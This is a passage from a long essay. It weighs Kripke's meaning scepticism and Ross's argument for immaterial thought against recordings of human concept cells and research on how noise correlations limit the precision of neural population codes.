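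Blackburn also appeals to repeating the steps you already use. This is promising because adding in columns requires only 200 basic results, one for each pair of digits with or without a carried 1, and you are disposed to get all of them right. But these results don't determine how the steps combine. Your dispositions fit both the rule "continue until there are no digits left" and the rule "continue until there are no digits left or you have done a trillion columns".

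Mistakes are another problem for the view that dispositions determine meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so says that 19 + 19 is 28. We would like to say that Smith is adding badly, but on this view Smith means "add without carrying", and the answer is correct.

In 2020, Jared Warren proposed counting only a person's dispositions in normal situations, when the person isn't drunk, exhausted or drugged. He also requires that, in these situations, wrong answers become vanishingly rare compared with right ones as the person answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that someone who meant a quus-like function but consistently made mistakes could have the same dispositions as someone who meant addition. Warren could reply that no such person is possible, because on his theory anyone with those dispositions means addition. The objection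 doesn't refute him, but his theory doesn't help with Smith, who makes the same mistake when sober and well rested.

Dispositions show that one of Ross's claims is hasty, because the physical facts can settle more than a machine's actual outputs. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a complete description of an adding machine settles what it would print for any numbers anyone could type in. But that description also settles when the machine's parts would wear out, so the function it picks out includes whatever the machine would print as it broke down. To say that the machine adds, we need a further fact that makes some of its possible outputs correct and others faulty. Kripke thinks dispositions can't provide this fact, because they determine what you will answer, not what you should answer. Theories of function are meant to derive a standard of correctness from selection or learning,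 but the history of selection and learning also covers only finitely many cases.

Brian Leftow suggests that the brain and its surroundings together might determine an exact meaning even if the brain alone doesn't. Feser answers that we can treat the brain and its surroundings as one large machine and ask the same question about that. His answer works if only the machine's outputs matter, but it is weaker if some relation between the brain and the world makes certain outputs correct.

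### Whether some functions are more natural than others

David Lewis thought that "plus" means addition because addition is more natural than quus. In a 1983 paper he argued that adding large numbers continues what we did before, while following quus requires a switch. According to Lewis, when several meanings fit people's use of a word equally well, the word has the most natural one. This would rule out every quus-like function, including those that differ from addition only for numbers nobody could ever reach.

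The reply works only if the world contains objective facts about which properties and functions are natural, and these facts help determine what people mean. Lewis had other reasons to believe in natural properties, since he also used them to explain what makes something a law of nature. But Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could apply both to physical properties, such as electric charge, and to mathematical functions. The reply also raises the question of how people know what they mean, since they don't seem to work out that they mean addition by comparing how natural different functions are.

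In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers argues that naturalness matters mainly because speakers care about it. People who know the facts about gold and fool's gold judge that "gold" refers only to the chemical element. Chalmers thinks "plus" refers to addition for a similar reason, as people's judgments about particular pairs of numbers show. If naturalness could overrule such judgments, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and most people would be wrong about where Europe ends.

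This is a good objection to letting naturalness overrule speakers, but Lewis's answer to Kripke requires naturalness only to break ties. Plus and quus are tied if they differ only for numbers too large for anyone to consider. Chalmers thinks tie-breaking may be the best option for someone who holds Lewis's view, though he finds the resulting picture odd. Ross could still object that a function's naturalness isn't a physical fact. If that's right, Lewis's reply would defend the claim that a brain can mean addition, but not the claim that physical facts alone determine what it means.

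### Whether the problem is only about knowledge

The philosopher Peter Dillard argues that Ross confuses what we can know with what is the case. His paper *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) concludes that Ross doesn't establish that thinking is immaterial. According to Feser, one of Dillard's objections is that the facts may settle which function a person has in mind even if the physical evidence doesn't.

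In a later article, Dillard compared thinking to cell division. In mitosis, a cell produces two nuclei with the same chromosomes as the original. Dillard imagines "schmitosis", which gives the same result for a very large number of divisions and then produces completely different chromosomes. Everything biologists have observed fits both processes, yet cells undergo mitosis and not schmitosis, and nobody concludes from this that cell division is immaterial.

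Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that cell division has no meaning, so it isn't a relevant comparison. He also points out that Kripke's argument doesn't depend on a lack of evidence, since Kripke held that even an all-knowing God couldn't find a fact that made "plus" mean addition.

The first reply challenges Ross's second premise, which covers all physical processes, including those without meaning. His main example is an adding machine, which on his view doesn't mean anything. If a cell can definitely undergo mitosis and not schmitosis, some physical processes do have a definite form. Ross can answer that nature does contain definite structures, such as benzene rings, but that these aren't "pure functions" like addition because their descriptions include the kind of matter they are made of. The second premise must therefore apply only to pure functions,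 and it needs support from the argument about machines, since Dillard's example shows that not every invented alternative makes a process indefinite.

Another objection is that Ross confuses a thought with what it is about. Robert Pasnau has made this objection to a similar argument by Aquinas. Someone can think about a red car without having a red thought, so a thought about a definite function might not have a definite form itself. Feser replies that Ross's claim is about the thinking itself, because someone who squares a number is actually squaring as well as thinking about it. The reply succeeds for squaring, but it doesn't directly extend to concepts such as "dog", because thinking about a dog isn't doing anything dog-like. For these concepts, Ross suggests a parallel argument that no physical process has a definite content.

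### Maps in the brain

The philosopher Paul Churchland offers a different account of content in *Plato's Camera* (2012). As Feser describes it, the basic unit of thought is a pattern of activity across a population of neurons, rather than a judgment that is true or false. The possible patterns form something like a map, which represents the world by sharing its structure. A map can be better or worse in various ways, but Churchland doesn't think the logician's notion of truth applies to it.

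Feser accuses him of changing the subject. If the patterns aren't true or false and have no logical relations to each other, Feser sees no reason to call them thoughts. He also argues that maps have the same problem as words. Nothing about the lines on a road map makes an inch stand for one mile rather than ten, and a scale printed in the corner is just more marks that need interpreting.

The example of scale shows that structure alone doesn't determine everything a map represents. Structure still determines a lot, since changing the scale doesn't change which towns lie between which others. Churchland could add that the way an animal uses its map determines the distances, though Feser would then ask what makes one use correct. A more serious difficulty is that mathematicians prove things about all whole numbers, and their proofs depend on truth and logical form. Churchland's account may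 suit concepts with better and worse examples, but he would need to explain how neural activity without truth or logical form amounts to proving a theorem.

### Whether human thought is so definite

One could also reject the first premise by denying that even mathematical thought is completely definite. Feser attributes this view to W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett, among others. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but with suitable changes to the rest of the translation it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit". Quine thought nothing settles which translation is right.

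Ross calls the consequences of this reply "astronomical". If people only simulate addition, nobody has ever really added two numbers or made a valid inference. This would undermine mathematics, the sciences that rely on it, and any argument that thought is indefinite. Ross and Feser also think it is self-defeating to deny that people add, because the denial requires a definite idea of what adding is.

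Kripke, in a response he attributed to Wittgenstein, accepted that no fact makes "plus" mean addition but kept the practice of saying that people mean it. We may say so when someone's answers agree often enough with everyone else's. Quine similarly suggested that we can treat people as meaning the same as we do if our words don't draw blank stares or puzzled looks. But agreement isn't the same as correct reasoning. Many people would accept "if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it is raining", which is invalid because someone might have washed the streets. The sceptic can also ask what "agreement" means, and the whole community has done only finitely many sums.

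Some of the consequences are less serious than Ross suggests. Suppose it is indefinite whether your reasoning follows modus ponens or a form that differs from it only for sentences with more than 10¹⁰⁰ words. No inference you could ever make would lead from true premises to a false conclusion because of this difference. Mathematics and science would be as reliable as they are now, although you couldn't say that your reasoning was valid in every possible case.

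The charge of self-defeat is harder to answer. To describe this example, we have to distinguish modus ponens from its rival, which seems to require a definite idea of each. Someone who denies the first premise could accept that people can distinguish addition from any rival they can describe, but hold that "addition" and "every number" remain slightly indefinite in ways nobody could notice. That denial would be slightly indefinite too, but a vague sentence can still be true, as "most heaps have no exact boundary" may be. So the position isn't clearly contradictory, but anyone who holds it has to give up the idea that people mean addition exactly.

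### Which premise carries the weight

The first premise is easy to accept if it means only that people really add. The argument depends mainly on the second, for which Ross needs to show that no physical fact could make real addition possible. Kripke's argument can't show that by itself, since he also applied it to mental images, feelings and anything else in the mind that might give a word its meaning. If it succeeds everywhere, immaterial thinking is no more definite than physical processes. Ross and Feser therefore have to explain why immaterial thinking is an exception.

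Feser explains this by arguing that a concept is a sign with no nature apart from what it means. A written word also has a shape and a chemical composition, so the same marks could have meant something else. On his view, a concept has no such further features, so the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret. He adds that some signs must be like this, because if every sign got its meaning from other signs, the explanation of meaning would never end.

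Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, one we can't explain in other terms. He called this idea desperate because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums. Feser replies that Kripke simply assumes that meaning must be explicable in terms of something else, and that a mystery is better than an incoherent theory.

But if basic facts about meaning are acceptable, a materialist can appeal to them too. A living brain or a person might have the property of meaning addition, even though nobody can deduce this from a description of neurons. Feser would answer that a brain state always has other properties, such as a location, so it could have existed with a different meaning. This isn't obvious, because a state can have several properties without being able to lose any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia,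 philosophers who accept basic facts about meaning disagree about whether two people who were alike in every other respect could mean different things. Boghossian thinks that if meaning is definite, non-mental facts, including facts about dispositions, can't fully determine it. Others think meaning can depend on such facts even though we can't explain it in terms of them.

A materialist who takes this route must give up explaining exact meaning in terms of neurons, but Ross and Feser don't explain it in terms of anything else either. Their argument strongly supports the claim that no record of responses, however accurate, determines an exact meaning, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a thinker whose thoughts have exact meanings must be partly immaterial.

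## Whether any neuron responds to one concept and nothing else

Ross's argument applies even to a perfect detector. Recordings can help answer the separate question of whether brains contain one.

Researchers can compare the single-concept view with the graded view by plotting a semantic tuning curve, which shows how a cell's response changes as things become less similar in meaning to the one that activates it most. An all-or-none cell's curve would stay high for everything that falls under the concept and then drop straight to baseline, while a graded cell's curve would slope. A slope alone doesn't rule out exact selectivity, because the cell could still respond more to every member of the concept than to any non-member.

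### How the choice of pictures can create a category

Suppose a cell fires 15 spikes per second above its baseline for a Labrador, and its response falls along a bell curve as things get further from "Labrador" in meaning. The response is about 9 spikes per second at one standard deviation, which might be a poodle, 2 at two standard deviations, perhaps a wolf, and 0.2 at three. A researcher who shows a Labrador, a guitar, an actor and the Eiffel Tower will see one strong response and three that look like baseline firing. An all-or-none cell would produce the same result, so the researcher can only distinguish the two by including related pictures, such as the poodle and the wolf.

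Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, make a similar criticism of research on whole brain regions. Researchers usually identify parts of the visual cortex as selective for faces, scenes or tools by comparing responses to two or a few kinds of picture. Ritchie and colleagues used brain scans of three people who had seen pictures of 720 kinds of thing. In a region regarded as face-selective, the average response was much stronger to nine face concepts than to nine object concepts. But when they ranked all 720 by response strength, the responses declined smoothly, without a step between faces and everything else.

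The ten most effective concepts included animals and body parts, so at least one of the nine face concepts must have ranked below them. A preference for faces of any species could explain the animals, but not the body parts. The ranking is therefore good evidence against an exactly selective region. The smooth decline alone wouldn't rule out an exact boundary, since every face could still rank above everything else. The ranking is weaker evidence about single cells, because each measurement in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons. A region with some cells that respond only to faces and others that respond only to animals could produce the same ranking.

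The recordings by Rey and colleagues, described earlier as some of the best evidence for the single-concept view, are open to a version of this criticism. The researchers chose three to five pictures that had already activated cells, then added two more pictures and the names of the same people or things. This is a good test of whether a cell responds equally to different pictures of Jackie Chan, but it doesn't show how the cell would respond to a series of people who are more and more like him.

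Their test could also miss fairly large differences. Given how much the Jackie Chan unit's firing varied, a standard test with 30 presentations of each picture would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 spikes per second, which is nearly 40% of the unit's average increase over baseline. It would often miss smaller differences. But another of their analyses supports the all-or-none interpretation. A decoder could tell the effective pictures apart in 7 of 35 units when it used the strength of each response, and in 8 when it used only whether the unit responded, so the strength seems to have added little.

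*Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* attributes earlier findings of all-or-none responses to the choice of pictures. Researchers in those studies had chosen varied sets of pictures to activate as many cells as possible. The adaptation study used narrow categories, such as insects and clothes, and found cells that fired at different rates for different members of the same category.

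### A hundred pictures in ten categories

In the largest test with related pictures, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) showed 25 patients ten pictures from each of ten categories, including insects, birds, clothes and fruit (*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*). Each picture appeared ten times, and the patients pressed a key to say whether it showed something natural or man-made. Of 4,917 units in the medial temporal lobe, 785 responded to at least one picture.

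Many of these units were still very selective. In the hippocampus, 57% of the responsive units responded to only one of the 100 pictures. The figure was 54% in the entorhinal cortex (which connects the hippocampus with the neocortex), 43% in the amygdala and 35% in the parahippocampal cortex. A unit that responds to one insect and not to the other nine is not a detector for insects in general. When a unit responded to several pictures, those pictures often came from the same category. Overall, the units were less selective than in earlier studies with unrelated pictures, as one would expect if cells have narrow semantic tuning curves.

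How selective a unit looks also depends on what counts as a response. Reber and colleagues required a highly significant increase over the baseline, an average rate above 2 spikes per second, and at least one spike in more than half of the presentations. One unit responded most strongly to clothes, and a picture of a denim jacket evoked its fifth-strongest response, which fell just short of the criterion. A simple count would therefore record no response to the jacket.

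The researchers then analysed only the units that had not met the criterion for any picture. Two pictures from the same category still produced more similar patterns of activity across these units than two pictures from different categories. Simple measures of how alike the pictures looked did not group them the same way. Small changes in firing, which earlier studies had tended to treat as noise, therefore carry some information about categories.

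Reber and colleagues conclude that the cells have graded semantic tuning. Their evidence is strong for the population but weaker for single cells. About 59% of their units were multi-units, which combine spikes from several neurons. If a multi-unit includes one all-or-none cell for bees and one for beetles, it will seem to respond to both. Each concept was also represented by only one picture, so a unit that fired more for the bee than for the beetle could have been responding to some other difference between the two photographs.

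### Searching near the preferred picture

*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* tests the graded view more directly, using what engineers call a closed loop. The pictures a patient sees depend on how the patient's neurons have just responded:

1. The patient looks at pictures while a computer analyses the neurons' spikes in real time.
2. When a picture produces a response, the computer selects new pictures that are close to it in meaning and shows them next.
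3. The researchers plot the responses against the distance in meaning from the effective picture.

If a cell responded to a picture of a hamburger, for example, the patient might next see pictures of a sandwich and a pizza. A fixed set of 100 pictures would probably contain few things as similar to a hamburger as these.

The concept cells gave graded responses that followed semantic tuning curves. The curves varied in width and steepness and were steepest in the hippocampus, where a small change in meaning changed firing the most. Regions also had different preferences, such as food in the amygdala. Reber and colleagues had likewise found that amygdala units responded to food more often than to other things.

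The study also compared several kinds of model for predicting the activity of the whole population of neurons. Category models treat all pairs of fruit as equally similar, while another kind uses a network of linked concepts. Semantic vector models give each concept a position in a continuous space with many dimensions, where concepts with similar meanings lie close together, so an apple can be closer to a pear than to a pineapple. The vector models fitted the activity best, which suggests that differences in meaning within a category also affect the neurons.

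This is the best evidence so far that concept cells are graded, but a sloping curve can also come from averaging all-or-none responses. Suppose ten cells each respond fully up to some distance and not at all beyond it, and that distance differs between cells. Their average response will fall in ten small steps, although no cell ever responds partially. The same can happen within one cell if the model's distances don't match the patient's own concepts. At a given distance, the cell might respond fully to half of the pictures and not at all to the others. To rule this out, researchers would need to show each nearby picture many times, as Rey and colleagues did with theirs, and check whether single pictures reliably produce intermediate responses.

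Even if the cells turn out to be all-or-none, they still respond to several things with similar meanings. A cell that fired equally for hamburgers, sandwiches and pizzas couldn't be exactly selective for hamburgers, though it might be exactly selective for a broader concept.

Rey and colleagues explain how cells with nearly all-or-none responses could still represent degrees of relatedness. They estimate that about 80% of the cells that respond to one picture of Bill Clinton also respond to another picture of him, about 40% to his written name, about 4% to a picture of Hillary Clinton, and fewer than 1% to a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi. On this account, the number of shared cells reflects how closely two things are related, even if the firing of each cell doesn't, and no cell would need to respond to only one person.

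### Faces that look alike

A cell may respond to several people because they look alike rather than because the patient associates them with one another. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in four experiments with 19 patients, reported in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*. In the main experiment, 12 patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each.

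A neuron counted as an identity neuron if its firing differed significantly between celebrities and its response to at least one was two standard deviations above its average response to all of them. Of the 1,577 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 155 met both criteria. Of these, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to more than one.

To find out what the celebrities had in common, Cao and colleagues ran the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces. They used the network's activity to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar-looking faces close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the celebrities that activated the neuron lay in a single region of the map. They call neurons with such a region "feature neurons". When they searched all the neurons, including those that had not qualified as identity neurons, they found 417 feature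 neurons.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga doubt these results. They object that each photograph appeared only once and that the criterion for a response was weak, so many responses could be false positives. They also find the regions arbitrary and convoluted, with many weak responses inside them and many strong ones outside. They argue that the responses come too late to reflect the perception of a face, and that learned associations between the celebrities might explain them.

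The objection to the criterion is a good one, because the first test used a 5% significance level. About 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass it by chance, which is half the number of identity neurons. The second requirement removes few of these, because if a neuron's responses to 50 celebrities followed a bell curve, the response to about one celebrity would exceed the cutoff by chance. There were still far more identity neurons than expected by chance, but it is hard to know which of them passed by chance.

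Although each photograph was shown only once, averaging over the ten photographs of each celebrity, or over the dozens usually contained in a region, reduces the noise. However, averaging doesn't show whether a neuron would respond reliably to any one photograph, as an exactly selective neuron would have to.

The objection about timing relies on the wrong figure. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite a delay of 438 milliseconds, but this was for neurons that responded to a single celebrity. The feature neurons that responded to several celebrities began to respond after 264 milliseconds, and neurons that responded to associated celebrities after 387 milliseconds. An interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre gives about 400 milliseconds as typical for concept cells, well after a person has recognised what is in the picture. The feature neurons therefore respond early enough to belong to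 a separate stage before the concept cells, as Cao and colleagues suggest.

Learned associations are harder to rule out with celebrities, since the patients tended to rate people who looked alike as related in other ways too. Cao and colleagues therefore also used photographs of strangers. For 26 of the feature neurons they had found with celebrities, the neuron's preferred region also contained some of the strangers. These neurons responded slightly more, by about 0.18 standard deviations, to strangers inside the region than to strangers outside it. In another experiment, 61 of 658 neurons had a preferred region for computer-generated faces. The patients can't have learned anything about the people shown, who don't exist, although a face might have reminded them of someone they knew.

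Neurons that track appearance and neurons that track associations probably both exist. Cao and colleagues compared the two explanations for 62 neurons. Each neuron responded to several celebrities, so none was exactly selective for one person. Appearance alone explained 16 of the neurons, associations alone explained 6, both played a part in 21, and neither explained the other 19.

Results for objects seem similar. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports that 106 of 928 neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded more strongly to objects in a particular region of an object map. A typical region contained 20 to 30 images from 10 to 15 categories, or about two images per category. A neuron that responds to only two of the dogs, two of the chairs and two of the cups is a poor detector for any of those categories.

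Other properties of a picture can also affect a neuron's firing. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* describes neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus whose firing reflected how memorable a picture was. If the most memorable pictures in a set happened to be of dogs, such a neuron could appear to respond selectively to dogs.

### Recognising characters in a film

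In *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity in the human medial temporal lobe*, Gerken and colleagues recorded from 2,286 neurons while 29 patients watched a full-length film, which is closer to everyday vision than single objects on a blank screen. They then trained an artificial network to predict from 1.6 seconds of neural activity which characters were on screen, whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and whether there had just been a cut.

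Few neurons responded when a particular character appeared. For a character called Summer, 46 did, or about 2%. When the researchers removed the neurons that responded to a character, the network could still recognise that character almost as well. Neurons that did not meet the criterion for a response were even more useful for recognising the character than those that did. For cuts, however, the neurons that responded were also the most useful for detecting them.

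These results suggest that a population can carry information about a person without relying on cells that respond strongly to that person. But a reviewer whose comments were published with the paper points out that the criterion tested whether a neuron responded to Summer, not whether it responded only to her. A neuron that fires for four characters meets the criterion for each of them but doesn't help much to tell them apart. The reviewer also notes that the responses were weak, perhaps because the patients didn't know the actors. In an earlier study with pictures of famous people, by contrast, the non-responsive neurons added no information.

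Another reviewer objects that the researchers did not account for correlations between the things they decoded. If a character often appears in the same flat, for example, the network might identify her correctly most of the time by recognising the flat, even if no neuron responded to her.

*Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* also found that decoding didn't depend on selective cells. Ten patients watched a video and later recalled it, and a network predicted from their neurons' activity which characters they were recalling. Of 626 units, 37 had responded to only one of ten main characters. The predictions were no more accurate for characters that had more of these units. But 37 units across ten patients and ten characters average only 0.37 per patient for each character, so there was little chance of finding a relationship.

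A decoder can also use information that a brain might not. Gerken and colleagues combined neurons from all 29 patients, and the combined set outperformed any single patient's neurons, but a patient's brain has access only to its own neurons. Successful decoding shows that the recorded activity contains the information, but not that the patient uses it.

### How the task changes a cell's responses

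A neuron's responses can depend on the patient's task. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021), 12 patients compared pictures. Of 61 concept neurons, 33 also fired, after a delay, for pictures other than their preferred one, but only when the patient had to compare those pictures with the preferred one.

A cell that responds most strongly to biscuits might also fire while a patient looks at a car and decides whether the car is bigger than a biscuit. This response is a false alarm if the cell signals that a biscuit is on the screen, but correct if it signals that the patient is thinking about a biscuit. We therefore can't count a cell's errors until we have decided what it represents, and theories of content disagree about how to decide that.

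The same group later tested whether the question a patient is answering affects concept cells. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded from 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. In each trial, the patient read a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", saw two pictures in turn, and then chose the picture that best answered it. Each session used five questions and four pictures.

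The firing of 597 neurons depended on the picture, but the researchers had chosen pictures that activated cells in an earlier session, so this number doesn't show how common such neurons are. The firing of 200 neurons depended on the question, and 73 of these also depended on the picture. One neuron responded to a biscuit whatever the question was. Another responded to every picture, but only after the question "Older?". A third fired most for a hamburger, and even more when the patient had to say which thing they had seen more recently in real life. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations, such as a train after a question about which image was brighter.

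The researchers found no general effect of the question on 524 of the 597 neurons (88%), so these neurons seem to carry much the same information in different tasks. This supports one part of the single-concept view, but it doesn't show that each neuron is selective for one concept. A neuron that distinguishes a biscuit from three other pictures might also respond to a cracker. A firing rate can also be hard to interpret. For the hamburger neuron, a moderate rate could mean that the picture shows something rather like a hamburger, or that it shows a hamburger and the patient is answering a different question.

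### What a silent cell can show

One reliable response to a non-member shows that a cell is not exactly selective for a category, but a lack of responses shows only that the cell doesn't respond to the things the patient saw. To be 95% confident that a cell responds to fewer than 1 in 10,000 other things, researchers would have to show the patient about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no response to any. If they showed each one six times, at 1.5 seconds per presentation, the test would take 75 hours, and the patients usually stay in hospital for only seven to ten days. Even after such a test, a cell in someone who knows 20,000 things could still respond to one or two others.

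A closed-loop search is more efficient because it tests the pictures most likely to cause false alarms. But it may miss associations that depend on a patient's own life. If a patient met her dentist at a friend's wedding, a cell that responds to the friend might also respond to the dentist. A computer that chooses pictures by their general meaning would be unlikely to show the dentist. It could also miss a stranger who looks like the friend.

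Researchers can also miss the most selective cells because nothing shown in the session makes them respond. Niediek and colleagues point out that any of their non-responsive units might have been a concept cell if the patient had seen the right thing. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things and sees pictures of 100 of them, chosen at random. A cell that responds to only one thing has a 0.5% chance of responding during the session. A cell that responds to 100 things has about a 39% chance, so researchers are almost 80 times more likely to notice it. Using familiar pictures raises both chances, but the less selective cell is still more likely to be noticed.

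The recordings therefore can't rule out exactly selective cells. But none of these studies has identified a cell that responded to every picture of one thing and stayed silent when tested thoroughly with things close to it in meaning, appearance and personal association. Even the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow. Anyone who bases exact meanings on single cells has to rely on cells that nobody has yet found, or explain how a brain could get an exact answer by combining cells that each respond to several things.

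## Whether imprecise neurons limit the precision of the whole

Two cells can be more selective together than either is alone. Suppose one cell fires to dogs, wolves and foxes, and another to dogs, cats and rabbits. Only dogs activate both, so a third cell that needs input from both would be exactly selective for dogs among these five animals. But real cells also fire unreliably, so a brain has to deal with noise as well as broad responses.

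### Averaging out the noise

*d*′ (read "d-prime") is a standard measure of how well a noisy neuron separates two things. It is the difference between the neuron's average responses to the two things, divided by the standard deviation of its responses. For the dog cell in the first section, *d*′ was about 3.4. Many neurons have a much lower *d*′. If *d*′ is 0.5, an observer who guesses from one response whether a dog or a fox is present will be wrong about 40% of the time, assuming the noise follows a bell curve and the two animals are equally likely.

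Now add up the responses of *N* such neurons. The difference between the two average totals is *N* times what it was for one neuron. If the noise is independent, the variances add up too, so the standard deviation is only √*N* times as large. The *d*′ of the pool is therefore

*N* × *d*′ / √*N* = *d*′ × √*N*.

For 100 neurons this gives 5, and the error rate falls from 40% to about 0.6%.

Neurons in the cortex share some of their noise, however. Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2016), in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*, report that the correlation between two neurons' responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus usually averages between 0.01 and 0.2. If every pair in the pool has a noise correlation of *ρ*, the *d*′ of the pool becomes

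*d*′ × √(*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)).

The table shows the error rates for neurons with a *d*′ of 0.5.

| Neurons in the pool | Errors with independent noise | Errors with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 21% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 22% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 22% |

Monkeys judging the direction of moving dots did little better than an observer could do with the single best neuron recorded. In 1994 Ehud Zohary and colleagues looked for the reason and found that neurons with similar preferences shared some of their noise. Averaging can't remove shared noise, which could explain the monkeys' limited performance. With a noise correlation of 0.1 between neurons, even an unlimited number would do no better than ten independent ones.

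### When shared noise does harm

The calculation assumes that all the neurons fire more for dogs than for foxes. If half of them prefer foxes, the observer can subtract the total firing of the fox neurons from that of the dog neurons. Noise that raises the firing of every neuron equally then cancels out. With 50 neurons of each kind and the same correlation of 0.1, the error rate is about 0.4%, slightly lower than with independent noise.

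Kohn and colleagues give a similar example with neurons that each prefer a different value of a stimulus, such as the tilt of a line. If we arrange the neurons in order of preference, their activity forms a hill, and the position of the hill indicates the tilt. Noise that affects every neuron equally makes the hill taller or shorter but doesn't move it. If neurons with similar preferences share more noise than other neurons, the noise can distort the hill and move its peak, which makes the estimate of the tilt wrong.

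In *Information-limiting correlations*, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) found that shared noise caps a population's information only when it looks exactly like a change in the stimulus. This noise produces what they call differential correlations, which for each pair of neurons are proportional to the product of the slopes of their tuning curves. For example, if a flaw in the signal from the eye makes a line tilted at 45 degrees reach the cortex as if it were tilted at 46, every neuron there responds as it would to a 46-degree line, and nothing in their joint activity reveals the mistake. The pool of identical dog neurons had the same problem, because noise that made them all fire faster could not be distinguished from their response to a dog.

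Researchers usually measure the effect with linear Fisher information, *I*, which shows how finely the best weighted sum of the neurons' responses can separate similar stimuli. The standard deviation of the best estimate is 1/√*I*. If *I*₀ is the information a population would carry without differential correlations, and *ε* is the variance of the error that all the neurons share, then

1/*I* = 1/*I*₀ + *ε*.

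Suppose a single neuron can indicate the tilt of a line with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the noise in each neuron is independent, combining 100 of them would reduce this to 1 degree, and combining 10,000 would reduce it to 0.1 degrees. If the signal from the eye also adds an error of 1 degree that all the neurons share, 100 neurons achieve about 1.4 degrees and 10,000 achieve just over 1 degree, but no number of neurons can get below 1 degree.

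Fisher information only concerns small changes in a stimulus. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) reports that in a two-neuron model, stronger differential correlations always reduced Fisher information, yet they increased the mutual information between the stimulus and the responses, a measure that takes the whole range of stimuli into account. So noise that limits fine distinctions doesn't have to limit coarse ones in the same way.

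### Neurons that outperform the mouse

Differential correlations are hard to observe directly because they are probably very small and mixed with larger, harmless correlations, so researchers look for their effects instead. One method combines each neuron's response to a stimulus with other neurons' responses from different showings of that stimulus, which removes the shared noise. According to *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022), this increases the information in most recordings, so shared noise usually reduces information. That doesn't establish a ceiling, because the information could still grow slowly without limit as neurons are added.

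Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for a ceiling on the information carried by neurons in the primary visual cortex of four mice. They recorded from about 330 neurons at a time while the mice watched faint moving stripes. Each added neuron contributed less information than the one before. A model with a ceiling implied that tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in this area, would carry 95% of the information about the stripes' direction. In the model, those neurons would carry 19 times the ceiling's information without the noise that imposes it, so the code is very redundant.

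*High precision coding in visual cortex* (Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from many more neurons, up to 50,000 at a time. In the main test, mice saw striped patterns tilted between 43 and 47 degrees, with about 1,000 showings per degree. The researchers weighted each neuron's response and used the sum to judge whether a new pattern was tilted by more or less than 45 degrees. The judgment was right 75% of the time for a difference of about 0.35 degrees. Such sums also distinguished 45 degrees from 46 in 95% of tests. Mice in another laboratory's experiment needed a difference of about 29 degrees to tell patterns apart.

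A decoder's precision depends on how it weights the neurons. In a test with tilts all around the circle, a decoder that treated the neurons' noise as independent had a typical error of 2.3 degrees. With the same neurons, a decoder whose weights took the shared noise into account had a typical error of 1 degree.

These results show that very unreliable neurons can support very fine distinctions, but not that the mouse makes them. The researchers' computer learned the weights from thousands of patterns labeled with their tilt, and the rest of the mouse's brain may never have learned anything similar. Stringer and colleagues conclude that the later stages that use the signals limit the mouse, partly because noise in the primary visual cortex couldn't explain why a mouse's choices varied in a discrimination task. A mouse may use few of its neurons, or use them badly. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code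 Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (Sriram, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that single neurons respond very unreliably to patterns a mouse can barely tell apart, but that pooling 50 to 100 of them can account for the animal's performance.

Other studies found neural precision much closer to the animal's own. The population in one of Kafashan and colleagues' sessions would need a difference of about 15 degrees to tell two orientations apart. Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the study with the larger recordings, suspects that the results differ because of the number of neurons and stimuli, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021). Faint or moving stripes probably don't explain the whole difference, because the threshold stayed below 2 degrees when Stringer and colleagues tried them.

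A later analysis of their recordings found evidence against a ceiling. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalysed data from five of the mice. They confirmed that the largest patterns of shared noise overlap with the signal, but found that enough of the signal lies along smaller noise patterns to prevent a limit. In one mouse, they estimate that information grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons. At that rate, the population would need about 15 times as many neurons to halve the smallest difference it can detect, compared with four times as many if the noise were independent.

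Moosavi and colleagues also explain why others may have seen a ceiling that wasn't there. When they applied an earlier study's method to simulated neurons whose information had no limit, the information seemed to level off. This is a good reason to doubt the earlier ceilings, but their own conclusion also relies on extrapolating beyond the recorded neurons. The difference may not matter much for a real mouse, because its visual cortex has a limited number of neurons, and they can't recover detail that the eye never captured.

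### Why broad tuning can help

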